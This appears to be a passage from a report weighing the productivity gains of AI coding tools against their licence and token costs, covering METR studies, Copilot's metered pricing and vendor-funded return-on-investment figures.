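Yet work that nobody would have done by hand can still be valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. If Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on the fixes, they are worth less than that, but they could easily be worth several months of it.

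### From eight times the code to more than twice the value

Surveys and transcripts both depend on someone's estimate of the time without AI. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid this by inferring the gain from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa argued that the figure still implies that AI has probably more than doubled what a researcher there achieves.

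His argument assumes that a new line of code is as useful as an old one, so researchers really have 8 times as much code to work with. It also assumes that they spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. It assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half, such as deciding what to test and discussing results. This is cautious, because any help there would raise the gain. Finally, it assumes that researchers divide their time between coding and everything else in the way that produces the most valuable research.

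A standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, then gives the gain in value as

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

where M is the multiple by which code has grown and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. The result depends heavily on β. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, the gain would be exactly 2, and if they spent a quarter, it would be 1.68.

The Cobb–Douglas formula also fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. Kwa tried other values and found that they made little difference.

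| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed with AI | Share of time spent coding with AI | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When AI speeds up coding but extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding and gain by using the freed hours for that other work. In that case, they could have produced 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding 23 times as fast. When code can replace other work, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the same output.

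The weak-link model gave a much smaller gain because it kept human effort at each stage fixed, whereas Kwa lets researchers move the hours they save to whatever is holding them back. But at the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, AI would need to make coding about 270 times as fast to explain an eightfold increase in code. Either the elasticity is higher for Anthropic's researchers, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

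Kwa also considered that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes are costly. Allowing for this reduced the gain to between 2.33 and 2.66.

### Objections to Kwa's estimate

The premise about the usefulness of new code is the easiest to challenge, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's first trial added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Adjusting for this reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08.

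Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, and the newer models do not seem much wordier to him.

Researchers may also be writing code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies among all of a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. The formulas already assume that each extra line is worth less than the one before, so this objection holds only if people write more such code than is worth their time. Kwa thinks that is possible, since people may enjoy coding with agents or follow company policy.

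Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, gives these objections more weight. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. With β at 0.5, that would give a gain of about 1.6 times. Rush still finds a doubling for individual researchers plausible, but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

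Even a correct figure for researchers would not apply to the company as a whole. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Kwa considers this compatible with his estimate, because progress also depends on computing power. Under a formula he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, researchers who achieve 2.83 times as much would make overall progress 1.77 times as fast.

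### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic's code output has since grown far beyond the figure Kwa used. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), quoting the company's amended prospectus for its stock market listing, reports that the average amount of code each engineer contributed per day between July and September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions in September.

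With β at 0.5, Kwa's simplest formula would turn this into a gain of about 6.7 times, but the result now changes with the elasticity. It held steady at 8 only because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4. At 45, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a gain of 3.7 times and requires coding to be 550 times as fast, while an elasticity of 2 gives a gain of 12 times and requires coding to be 23 times as fast.

The assumption that new lines are as useful as old ones is also harder to defend. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, more than she could read carefully in a working day. She can no longer check that each line is needed, so line count is a much poorer guide to the value of her work than it was when she typed the code herself.

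## What the tools cost: licences, tokens and set-up

Checking and repairing AI-written code takes developers' time, and employers also pay for the tools. They pay a fixed fee for each developer with access, called a seat, and increasingly a charge for how much those developers use the models. They also pay staff to approve the tools, learn them and control the spending, and they pay for the computers that run the extra tests.

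### Copilot's move from a flat fee to a meter

GitHub charges companies $19 per user per month for Copilot Business and $39 for Copilot Enterprise. Individuals pay $10 a month for Pro and $39 for Pro+. Max costs $100 a month, according to SAMexpert (2026), which advises on software licences.

These prices have hardly moved, but what they buy has changed. Until June 2026 each plan included a monthly number of "premium requests" for advanced tasks, and customers could buy more, as Licensing School's *GitHub Pre-Purchase Plans* explains. A short question and an agent session lasting hours could use the same number of requests. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the growing cost of running the models and could not keep doing so. It announced metered pricing, which charges by the amount of model use, on 27 April, according to Foley's *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*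 (2026), and the change took effect on 1 June.

Under the new terms, GitHub converts model use into credits worth one cent each. A Business seat includes 1,900 credits a month and an Enterprise seat includes 3,900. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* explains that all of a company's seats draw on one pool. When the pool is empty, the company either pays for more credits or goes without the metered features until the next month. Autocomplete remains unlimited on paid plans.

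Since the included credits are worth exactly the price of the seat, the seat fee works as a minimum spend. A company with ten Business seats pays $190 a month if its developers use $150 worth of credits, and $400 if they use $400 worth.

From June to August, existing customers received larger allowances of 3,000 credits per Business seat and 7,000 per Enterprise seat. On 1 September these fell by 37% and 44%, so a company that budgeted from its summer bills would have budgeted too little.

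### Prices per token

GitHub calculates the credits from tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A token averages about four characters. GitHub charges the rates that the models' makers publish for direct use. The table lists some of these rates in dollars per million tokens, from GitHub's *How model pricing works* as of late November 2026.

| Model | Input | Input read from cache | Input written to cache | Output |
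|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 12.50 | 50.00 |

A cache is a stored copy of text the model has already processed. Reading it costs between a fortieth and a tenth of the normal input price for the models in the table, while storing it costs a quarter more than normal input.

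The most expensive model costs a hundred times as much per token as the cheapest. Some prices also depend on the size of the request. GPT-6 Astra's input price doubles above 272,000 input tokens, and Claude Haiku 5.5's rises fivefold above 100,000. Other prices are temporary. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $2 for input and $10 for output until 1 December, when both prices doubled.

### One task's bill

An agent uses far more tokens than a chat because it works in a loop and the model keeps no memory between steps. At each step, the software around the model resends the whole session, including the instructions, the request, every file the agent has opened and every test result. If a test fails, the software adds the error message to the session and the agent tries again.

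Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an agent to add a discount line to the invoice. The session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, and the resulting file or test output adds 1,500 more. After 30 steps the model has written 15,000 tokens and received 1.47 million, because each step sends it the whole session again. A single chat question with the same 20,000 tokens of context and a 500-token answer would have used about a seventieth as many tokens.

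Most of that input is repetition, which the cache makes cheap. With Claude Opus 5.5 the bill is as follows.

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input written to cache | 78,000 | $5.00 | $0.39 |
| Input read from cache | 1,392,000 | $0.20 | $0.28 |
| Output | 15,000 | $20.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | 1,485,000 | | $0.97 |

Without the cache, the same session would cost $6.18. Output makes up 1% of the tokens but almost a third of the bill, so a raw token count is a poor guide to cost.

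With the same number of tokens, the task would cost $0.03 on Claude Haiku 5.5, $1.66 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $3.12 on GPT-6 Astra. In practice a stronger model may need fewer steps, and a weaker one may fail and have to start again.

The cost of a session rises faster than its length. If the task took 60 steps instead of 30, the model would receive 3.2 times as much input and the bill on Opus 5.5 would be 2.3 times as high, at $2.21. Splitting a job into two sessions is often cheaper, as long as the model doesn't have to gather the same information again in the second.

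### Wasted steps and uneven bills

Agents also repeat work. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, examined 1,200 records of agents working on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source projects. They looked for three kinds of repetition: rereading code, writing a nearly identical script instead of reusing the old one, and rerunning a test when the code had not changed.

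At least one kind of wasted step appeared in 79% to 98% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. In one repair task, Claude Code reread 105 lines that a helper agent had already retrieved, wrote four nearly identical test scripts, and ran the same test eight times, getting the same error each time. Those steps accounted for 17% of the task's cost.

The waste depended heavily on the software around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, the waste averaged 7% of a task's cost in Claude Code and 21% in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler open-source agent. Claude Code's reading tool supplies line numbers and its editing tool shows what changed, so the model has less reason to look at the code again.

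Hu and colleagues then tried three remedies. A tool that lets the agent search code by its structure gave inconsistent results and in the worst case raised costs by 28%. Advice that the agents wrote for themselves, based on their own records, cut costs by at most 22%. A short set of general advice written by the researchers cut costs by 8% to 42%. Since 42% is more than the waste they had measured, the advice probably shortened other parts of the work too.

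An agent can take a different route each time it attempts the same task, so one cheap run is weak evidence of a saving. The researchers ran each agent without a remedy three times to measure how much its costs varied by chance, and treated a saving as robust only if it clearly exceeded that variation. A company comparing two tools on a handful of tasks should do the same.

GitHub estimates that an AI code review at "Balanced", the middle of its three effort levels, costs $1.50 on average and typically between $0.25 and $5. Customers can't work out the price beforehand because GitHub picks the model automatically and does not disclose which one it used. On 28 August GitHub (2026) announced that Balanced would become the default. If the shop's developer opens 12 pull requests a month and each gets one such review, the reviews alone use about $18 in credits, nearly all that come with her $19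 seat.

### What companies spend per developer

Usage is so uneven that the average bill is a poor guide to the typical developer. Suppose a company has 100 Copilot Business seats. Ninety-five developers use $10 worth of credits each, and five, who run agents all day, use $400 worth each. The median developer uses $10 and the average is $29.50. The five heavy users account for about two-thirds of the total, and the company pays $1,050 on top of its seat fees.

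The real spread may be wider. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026), the top 5% of users account for most consumption, and the heaviest users consume about 450 times as much as the lightest on the same licence. These figures come from an article that the computer maker HPE produced and *MIT Technology Review* published. HPE sells equipment for running models in-house, so it gains if metered prices look alarming.

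The same article is one source for the best-known case, in which Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April after expanding its use of Claude Code. Hu and colleagues make a narrower claim, that Uber "reportedly" exhausted its annual budget for AI coding. Neither account is first-hand or gives the size of the budget. If both are roughly right, Uber spent its budget about three times as fast as it had planned. This could be because of waste, or because Uber set the budget before agents became popular.

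The University of Minnesota analysed its Copilot use for June, the first month of metered charging, and found a need to control "runaway spend" (*What's New on the UMN Enterprise*, 2026). In July it capped each user at 40,000 credits a month, or $400, and invited anyone who needed more to ask. The cap is about ten times what an Enterprise seat includes, which suggests that it was aimed at a few very heavy users. The Indiana Office of Technology instead sets limits by agency, letting each state agency draw only as many credits from the shared pool as its own seats contribute.

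### Training, approval and test runs

Staff time can easily cost more than the licence. Suppose an employer pays $150,000 a year for a developer, including taxes, benefits and overheads, and she works 1,800 hours. Her time costs about $83 an hour, so one day of training costs $667, the price of almost three years of Copilot Business.

Companies may have to repeat security approval for each new model. Claude Fable 5.2 arrived in Copilot in November with data retention on by default. GitHub (2026) left the model switched off for companies until an administrator allows it, so someone at each company has to decide whether its code may be retained. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, security checks and legal approval helped determine when developers got the tools.

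Someone also has to manage the budgets, which companies can set for the whole business, an organisation within it, a cost centre or one person. A developer who reaches her personal limit loses access to Copilot even if credits remain in the company's pool. A low limit saves a few dollars of credits but could leave her without the tool halfway through a task.

Agents run tests more often than people do, and those runs take computing time. GitHub charges by the minute for automated runs on its own machines, through a service called Actions. Since 1 June it has charged for these minutes, as well as credits, when AI reviews code (GitHub, 2026). Its estimate of $1.50 per review excludes the minutes.

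### Will the tools cost more than the developers?

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicted in June 2026 that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It assumes that more suppliers will charge by use, that developers who now use AI lightly will become regular users, and that model prices will rise as suppliers try to recover their investment. It also expects developers to choose speed over saving money unless managers stop them.

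The announcement gives neither the salary nor the number of tokens behind the prediction. If a developer earns $120,000 and works 230 days a year, the tools would have to cost $522 a day to match her salary, which is the price of about 540 of the invoice tasks above on Claude Opus 5.5. If she earns $20,000, as many developers outside rich countries do, the figure is about 90 tasks a day. The Minnesota cap allows $4,800 a year, or 4% of the higher salary.

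Some people have probably passed that point already. Hu and colleagues cite reports of subscribers who got tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model use on a monthly plan. For the prediction to come true, the average developer would have to work more like them, running several agents for most of the day.

Recent models cost less than their predecessors, which doesn't support the assumption that prices will rise. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5 for input and output, and GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. The price of cached input, which matters most to agents, has fallen faster. Fable 5.2's input and output prices are 20% below Fable 5's, but its cached price is 80% below, so the invoice task now costs 47% less. But makers have kept adding stronger models at the top of the range, and developers tend to want the newest one.

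Gartner's other forecasts support both sides of the case. In March Gartner (2026) predicted that running a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, would cost suppliers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. According to Channel Dive, it did not expect suppliers to pass the savings on to business customers, partly because demand is moving to agents that need more tokens per task. In August Gartner (2026) predicted that the model cost of each agentic workflow, a multi-step job done by an agent, would rise more than fivefold through 2028. If the price of a token fell by 80% by then, a workflow would have to use 25 times as many tokens for its cost to rise fivefold. That is possible if agents take on much longer jobs, but each workflow would then also do much more work than one does today.

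Employers can also use cheaper models for routine work, as Gartner itself recommends. If the shop sent 70% of its tasks to Claude Haiku 5.5 and the rest to Fable 5.2, the average cost per task would fall from $1.66 to $0.52. If Haiku failed on 30% of its tasks and Fable had to redo them, the average would be $0.87, still about half of $1.66. HPE reports cutting its token costs by 30% to 50% by sending routine requests to models on its own machines, although it also uses that figure to advertise its products. The saving disappears if developers have to find the failures themselves, since a minute of a developer's time costs $1.39 at $83 an hour.

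The prediction therefore seems unlikely to come true for well-paid developers by 2028, unless the typical developer is supervising many agents at once by then. Even then, cost per developer would be the wrong figure to worry about, because a company would normally spend that much only if it got more finished work. For this reason, some prefer to track cost per merged pull request.

### Model use, experiments and labour in one currency

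METR (2026) proposed comparing agents with people using a measure called the expenditure horizon, which counts every cost in dollars, including the computing needed to test ideas. It is the budget at which an agent and a person, each given that amount, would improve the same program equally. Agents tend to do better with smaller budgets, because they quickly find the easy improvements, and people tend to do better with larger ones.

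METR estimated the cost of human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Answers from two prolific contributors implied that each 1% improvement in speed takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then ran AI agents on a version from March 2026 that already trained in about 86 seconds, in six runs that cost up to $10,000 each.

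GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and the longest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. People had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the project, so agents working alone had added little. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, though METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. Counting only tokens would therefore miss most of the expense of this kind of work.

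An employer should usually stop an agent before the horizon, the point at which the agent has cost as much as a person would for the same gain. Suppose an agent gains 1% for the first $500 and only another 0.2% for the next $2,500, while a person costs $2,500 per 1%. The horizon is $3,000, because a person would also need $3,000 to gain 1.2%. Running the agent that far saves nothing. Stopping it at $500 and having a person produce the last 0.2% for another $500 saves $2,000.

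METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the agents it tested are at least one generation old. It also compared agents with people working alone, whereas most professional developers now use an agent while supervising it. Few programming jobs consist of improving a single number.

### Does an hour of work cost more on longer tasks?

If agents cost more relative to people as jobs get longer, price will limit automation before ability does. Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions about this from the same METR tests. Those tests estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

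One method calculates a model's cost per hour of human work by dividing the spending limit per task at which its horizon stops growing by that horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the latter being as much as a software engineer costs. OpenAI's earlier model o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit. These figures rely on METR's estimates of both models' prices.

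The other method uses the cost of the tasks that the models completed. GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29. Across successive models, successful runs near the time horizon cost roughly 3% as much as a person would, with no upward trend. The two results differ so much because the first method takes a spending limit that has to cover the longest tasks a model ever completes and divides it by the length of a much shorter task.

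The second method is closer to what an employer would pay, but it counts only successes, and models may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks. Including failed runs raised the cost of some models but produced no upward trend. If each attempt costs 3% of the human price and half fail, a success costs 6% on average. On a two-hour task, ten minutes of a developer's time to find out which attempt worked would add another 8%.

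## Weighing the benefit against the cost

Companies usually justify buying AI coding tools by arguing that the tools save developers time, that developers put that time into useful work, that the software stays as good as before, and that the tools cost less than the time is worth. If all four claims are true, the company gains.

### Where the business case is weakest

Estimates of time saved are least certain when they cover developers who know their code well or rely on people's own sense of how much faster they work. In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

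Time saved on coding becomes useful work only if the later stages of development can handle the extra code. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, agents increased the number of pull requests much more than the amount of finished work.

The premise that code quality doesn't suffer is weak because most trials end before anyone has to maintain the code. Open-source projects also grew more complex after adopting Cursor or agents.

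The safest assumption used to be that AI coding tools were cheap, because a fixed licence costs less than a day of a developer's time. Metered pricing has changed that. In its report on the first half of 2026, Jellyfish found that the median user at a typical company cost $5 a month in August 2025 and $81 a month in June 2026.

The argument also assumes that an hour of a developer's time is worth what the employer pays for it. An extra hour may be worth less if the team has already built its best ideas, or more if it helps the team release a feature before a competitor does.

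### A formula for the net benefit

Put together, the premises give the yearly net benefit per developer:

Net benefit = L × (k × t × s − r) − P

| Term | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loaded cost of the developer | $180,000 for 1,800 hours |
| t | Share of her time spent on tasks AI helps with | 0.4 |
| s | Share of the time saved on those tasks | 0.3 |
| k | Share of the freed time that becomes useful output | 0.5 |
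| r | Other people's extra review, plus later repair, as a share of the year | 0.02 |
| P | Price of the tools | $480 or $12,000 |

With these invented values, the developer spends 720 hours a year on tasks that AI helps with, and AI saves her 216 of them. Half of the saved time, 108 hours, becomes useful output. Extra review by her colleagues and later repairs take 36 hours, which leaves 72. At $100 an hour, the annual gain is $7,200 before subtracting the price of the tool.

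A gain of $7,200 a year is 15 times the cost of a $480 licence, but a company that spent $12,000 on tokens would be $4,800 worse off. That token bill, $1,000 a month, is high but not extreme. Jellyfish's *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer* cites Gartner figures from June 2026, in which nearly a quarter of technology leaders spent $200 to $500 per developer each month on tokens and about 6% spent more than $2,000.

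The values of t and s have to describe the same work. METR timed everything from reading the task to the last change after review, so its result should be paired with the share of the year a developer spends on such tasks. A saving measured in a short coding exercise should be paired with the smaller share she spends writing and testing code.

The formula leaves out work that developers do only because AI made it quicker, which can be valuable. It also leaves out harm to customers from faults, since r includes only the hours staff spend on repairs.

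### Counting the same hour twice

The most common mistake in filling in the formula is to count a cost twice. When a trial times whole tasks, s already accounts for the time the programmer spends prompting, reading and debugging, so r should include only other people's time and later repairs.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) adds up four monthly costs per developer: tokens, writing specifications for the AI, checking its suggestions, and rework. It estimates that writing a specification takes 45 to 90 minutes per medium-sized feature. At four features a month, that is three to six hours, or $300 to $600 at $100 an hour, which is more than the $100 to $250 it allows for tokens in moderate use. A company should subtract those hours if its estimate of time saved covers only the typing. An estimate from a trial like METR's already accounts for them, so subtracting them again would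 count them twice.

A similar overlap arises when k comes from firm-wide records. Chen and Stratton found little growth in finished work partly because reviews were slow, so a k taken from their study already includes review delay. With such a k, if half of r in the example is reviewing and half is repair, the company should subtract only the repair, and the gain before price is $9,000 instead of $7,200.

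Benefits can also be counted twice. A company that uses an hour saved by an AI tool to avoid hiring someone cannot also use that hour to build an extra feature.

### Break-even hours

At $100 an hour, a developer needs 4.8 useful hours a year to cover the $480 licence, a figure sellers like to quote because it sounds trivial, and 120 to cover the $12,000 of tokens. Both figures are hours left over after losses. In the example, the developer spends 36 hours on review and repair, and only half of the time she frees becomes useful, so she has to save about 82 hours to end the year with 4.8 useful ones.

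| Price per year | Useful hours needed | Hours she must save | Time saved on the tasks AI helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 72 | 10% |
| $480 | 4.8 | 82 | 11% |
| $2,976 | 30 | 132 | 18% |
| $12,000 | 120 | 312 | 43% |

The third price is $248 a month, the average that Jellyfish measured in May 2026. That average is unrepresentative, since more than half of users cost less than $100 a month and the top 1% cost at least $2,452.

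The cost of metered tools is easier to judge per task. The $7,200 gain comes from tasks that would take 720 hours by hand, so the developer can spend up to $10 on tokens for each hour of manual work she gives to an agent. The invoice task in the previous section cost $0.97 on Claude Opus 5.5, well within that limit if the task would have taken her at least half an hour by hand. She would spend $12,000 a year only if she ran agents for much longer or used them for work she would not otherwise do.

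Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, as saying that an engineer on $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. If L is $500,000, the tools would break even only if they freed half of her working year, meetings included, every freed hour produced useful output, and no extra review or repair was needed. Time saved on her existing work would almost certainly not justify that spending, though new work that she could not have done by hand might.

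### Which term matters most

Because k, t and s are multiplied together, a 10% rise in any of them raises the gain in the example by 15%. They differ in how uncertain they are. The table varies one term at a time over a range that is plausible given the evidence, with the others held at their example values.

| Term | Range | Gain before price |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved (s) | −0.19 to 0.56 | −$10,440 to $16,560 |
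| Freed time that becomes useful (k) | 0 to 1 | −$3,600 to $18,000 |
| Share of time on such tasks (t) | 0.2 to 0.6 | $1,800 to $12,600 |
| Others' review and later repair (r) | 0.05 to 0 | $1,800 to $10,800 |
| Loaded cost (L) | $90,000 to $270,000 | $3,600 to $10,800 |

The range for s runs from METR's first trial to the 2022 Copilot trial. These trials used different tools and very different tasks, so a company that knows which one its work resembles can narrow the range considerably. Companies have much less evidence for narrowing the range for k. Moving the price from $480 to $12,000 changes the result by $11,520, about as much as moving t across its whole range.

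The terms also affect one another. A developer can raise t by giving more of her work to AI, but if AI slows her down on the added tasks, s falls by more than t rises.

Repair probably deserves more weight than its row suggests. Herbold simulated software teams in 432 scenarios to find the cheapest mix of people and agents, counting the cost of faults that reached customers. Those faults were the largest cost, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding faults. An agent's ability mattered more than its token price, because a better agent needs less supervision and leaves fewer faults. These results depend on the rates Herbold assumed, so they are best read as a warning that a formula counting only repair hours can miss the cost of faults that reach customers.

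### A slowdown has no break-even price

If AI makes the developer slower, s is negative, so the total inside the brackets is negative and the company loses money even if the tool is free. With the 19% slowdown from METR's first trial, she loses 137 hours a year on the 720 hours of tasks. If only half of that time would have been useful, the company loses $10,440 a year, including the cost of review and repair but not the price of the tool. If all of it would have been useful, the loss is $17,280.

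A small time saving can still produce a net loss. In the example, a saving below 10% doesn't cover the 36 hours of extra review and repair. The new developers in METR's second trial had an estimated saving of 4%, which would mean a loss of $2,160 before counting the price of the tool. Without the extra review and repair, it would mean a gain of $1,440.

A company in this position should look at which tasks its developers use the tool for, since a discount on the tool will not help. Suppose AI cuts 30% from the time spent on half of the 720 hours of work and adds 20% to the other half. The developer saves 36 hours in total, but she would save 108 if she stopped using AI on the second half.

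### Studies that vendors pay for

The best-known published returns on investment come from consultants hired by vendors. Return on investment is the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost. In June 2026, Forrester estimated a 400% return over three years for GitLab's agent platform, or five dollars of benefit for each dollar spent.

GitLab commissioned the study and supplied the names of the customers. Forrester interviewed four managers and combined their companies into a hypothetical one with 150 users in the first year and 250 later. It calculated the largest benefit by multiplying the number of users by a loaded cost of $164,000, a 20% productivity gain and a further 50%, then subtracting 15% for risk, which gives $13,940 per user in the first year.

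Forrester's calculation uses the formula above with t × s = 0.2, k = 0.5 and r = 0. The 20% comes from the managers' own estimates. Including k makes Forrester more careful than most, though the 50% is a standard figure from its method, not a measurement from these companies. It counted the cost of credits, at about $2,000 per user in the first year, and of staff time for set-up, training and management, but not of extra review by colleagues or later repair.

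It also seems to have counted 15 people twice. These security and quality engineers are among the 150 users credited with a 20% gain, and they are then credited with a separate 40% time saving on their own work.

With this section's example values for t, s and r, the same company would gain $6,560 per user in the first year against costs of about $4,000, a return of about 60%. Forrester's own figures for the same benefit and year give a return of 245%. The tool would still pay for itself, but the result depends on four customers whom the vendor chose, which left out companies that tried the platform and gave it up.

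Microsoft's *The economics of enterprise AI* promotes another Forrester study, in which Microsoft's Foundry platform had a return of 327% over three years. Developer productivity was again the largest benefit, at $15.7 million.

### DORA's calculator

Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), by its DORA research programme and its consultants, gives more detail about its assumptions and estimates a much lower return. Its sample company has 500 technical staff with a loaded cost of $176,000 each per year. AI saves them a net 12.5% of their time, about an hour a day, which is worth $11 million a year. Six extra features a year bring in $990,000, and more frequent failures cost $344,000.

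Google estimates first-year costs of $8.4 million, of which the tools are a tiny part. It allows $250 per person for licences, $80 for extra usage and $9,600 for training. It also assumes that output drops by 15% for three months while people learn, which costs $3.3 million. The estimated return is 39%, but small changes to the inputs alter it substantially.

| Change to Google's example | Return in the first year |
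|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| No revenue from extra features | 27% |
| Tools cost $2,976 per person instead of $330 | 20% |
| Half of the saved time becomes useful output | −27% |
| Value 20% lower and costs 50% higher | −26% |

The last row uses Google's suggested multipliers for a cautious scenario. Google's base case values every saved hour at full salary, so k is 1. Google warns against double counting, but it includes both avoided hiring and extra features because it thinks companies get some of each. The calculator has no separate cost for reviewers' time. Users are supposed to subtract that time when they estimate the net time saved, but the calculator has no guidance on how much to subtract.

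The return is also lowest in the first year. If neither the training nor the dip in output recurs, the yearly cost falls to $265,000, and the second-year return is positive under every assumption in the table. Google sells AI coding tools, but its sample company shows that a firm can lose money on a tool in the first year and still earn a good return later.

### The British government's trial

The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports that British public sector staff who used GitHub Copilot or Gemini Code Assist between November 2024 and February 2025 saved an average of 56 minutes per working day. That is 12.6% of a 37-hour week, close to the 12% in the worked example.

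The figure comes from a survey in which respondents picked a number between 0 and 120 minutes in steps of ten, so nobody could report that the tool had slowed them down. The survey received 424 responses, while 1,273 people had activated a licence. If those who did not respond saved nothing, the average falls below 19 minutes. The Government Digital Service itself mentions optimism bias and the risk that people counted overlapping tasks twice.

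The usage records are less favorable than the survey. Copilot users accepted 15.8% of the lines it suggested, and only 39% of respondents said they had committed code from an assistant. The trial had no comparison group and did not measure code review by colleagues, later repairs, or the value of the work.

Even so, the Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) describes the results as the "backbone" of future business cases. A department that valued the 56 minutes saved each day at the $180,000 developer's rate of pay would claim $22,700 a year. If only half of that time became useful and review and repair took 2% of the year, the gain would be about $7,750. Either figure would cover the price of a licence at the time, so the trial supports buying a cheap subscription much better than a large token budget.

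Managers who see how long review takes are more doubtful. CloudBees' *AI coding tools speed up development but fail to cut costs* (2026), a vendor's survey of European IT leaders, found that 71% said AI had made development faster, but 34% reported at least an hour of review for every hour saved writing code. For that group, the tools save no time overall, so they are a net loss at any price, whoever does the reviewing.

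### Cost per merged pull request

Some companies track cost per merged pull request instead of estimating time saved. Newsroom America, summarising HPE's article, defines this measure as the total cost of AI-assisted development divided by the number of changes that pass review and merge, with rework and defects tracked alongside.

Many calculations of cost per unit of output count only tokens, which can reverse the result. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites vendor data in which the heaviest tenth of users merged nearly three times as many pull requests as the lightest tenth, at about 300 times the token cost per pull request. Suppose a light user merges 4 a month with $0.30 of tokens each and a heavy user merges 12 with $90 each. If both cost their employer $15,000 a month before tokens, a pull request costs $3,750 from the light user and $1,340 from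 the heavy one, although AI may not be the reason the heavy user merges more.

Oliveira's *Which AI Coding Tool Should You Pay For?* adds up the cost of the subscription, extra usage, infrastructure and all human time, including time spent on failed attempts, then divides the total by the number of accepted tasks. Unblocked's *Cost per merged PR* uses a stricter denominator, counting only changes that the team did not reverse or largely rewrite soon afterwards.

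The developer at the online shop merged 8 pull requests a month by hand and merges 9 with an agent. She costs the company $15,000 a month, so each pull request used to cost $1,875. With $1,000 a month of tokens, each now costs $1,778. If a colleague's review took 30 minutes before and takes 45 now, including that time raises the figures to $1,925 and $1,853, so the company still gains a little. But if she splits the same work into 18 smaller pull requests, the cost of each halves and the company gains nothing from the split.

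Average returns can also include work that developers would have done without AI. Jellyfish calculates the return on tokens as the revenue per pull request minus its token cost, divided by that cost, and concludes that heavy spending pays off once a pull request brings in about $69 to $100. Suppose the shop's developer uses $248 of tokens a month and each of her 9 pull requests brings in $100. The formula gives a return of 263%, but the tokens added only one pull request, so the shop spent $248 to earn an extra $100.

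A company needs to know what the next dollar buys. Jellyfish found that, across more than 300 companies, merged pull requests per user rose steeply with the first 0.7 million tokens and hardly at all after that. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks and found that the same engineer made about 10% more commits in a week with twice the token use.

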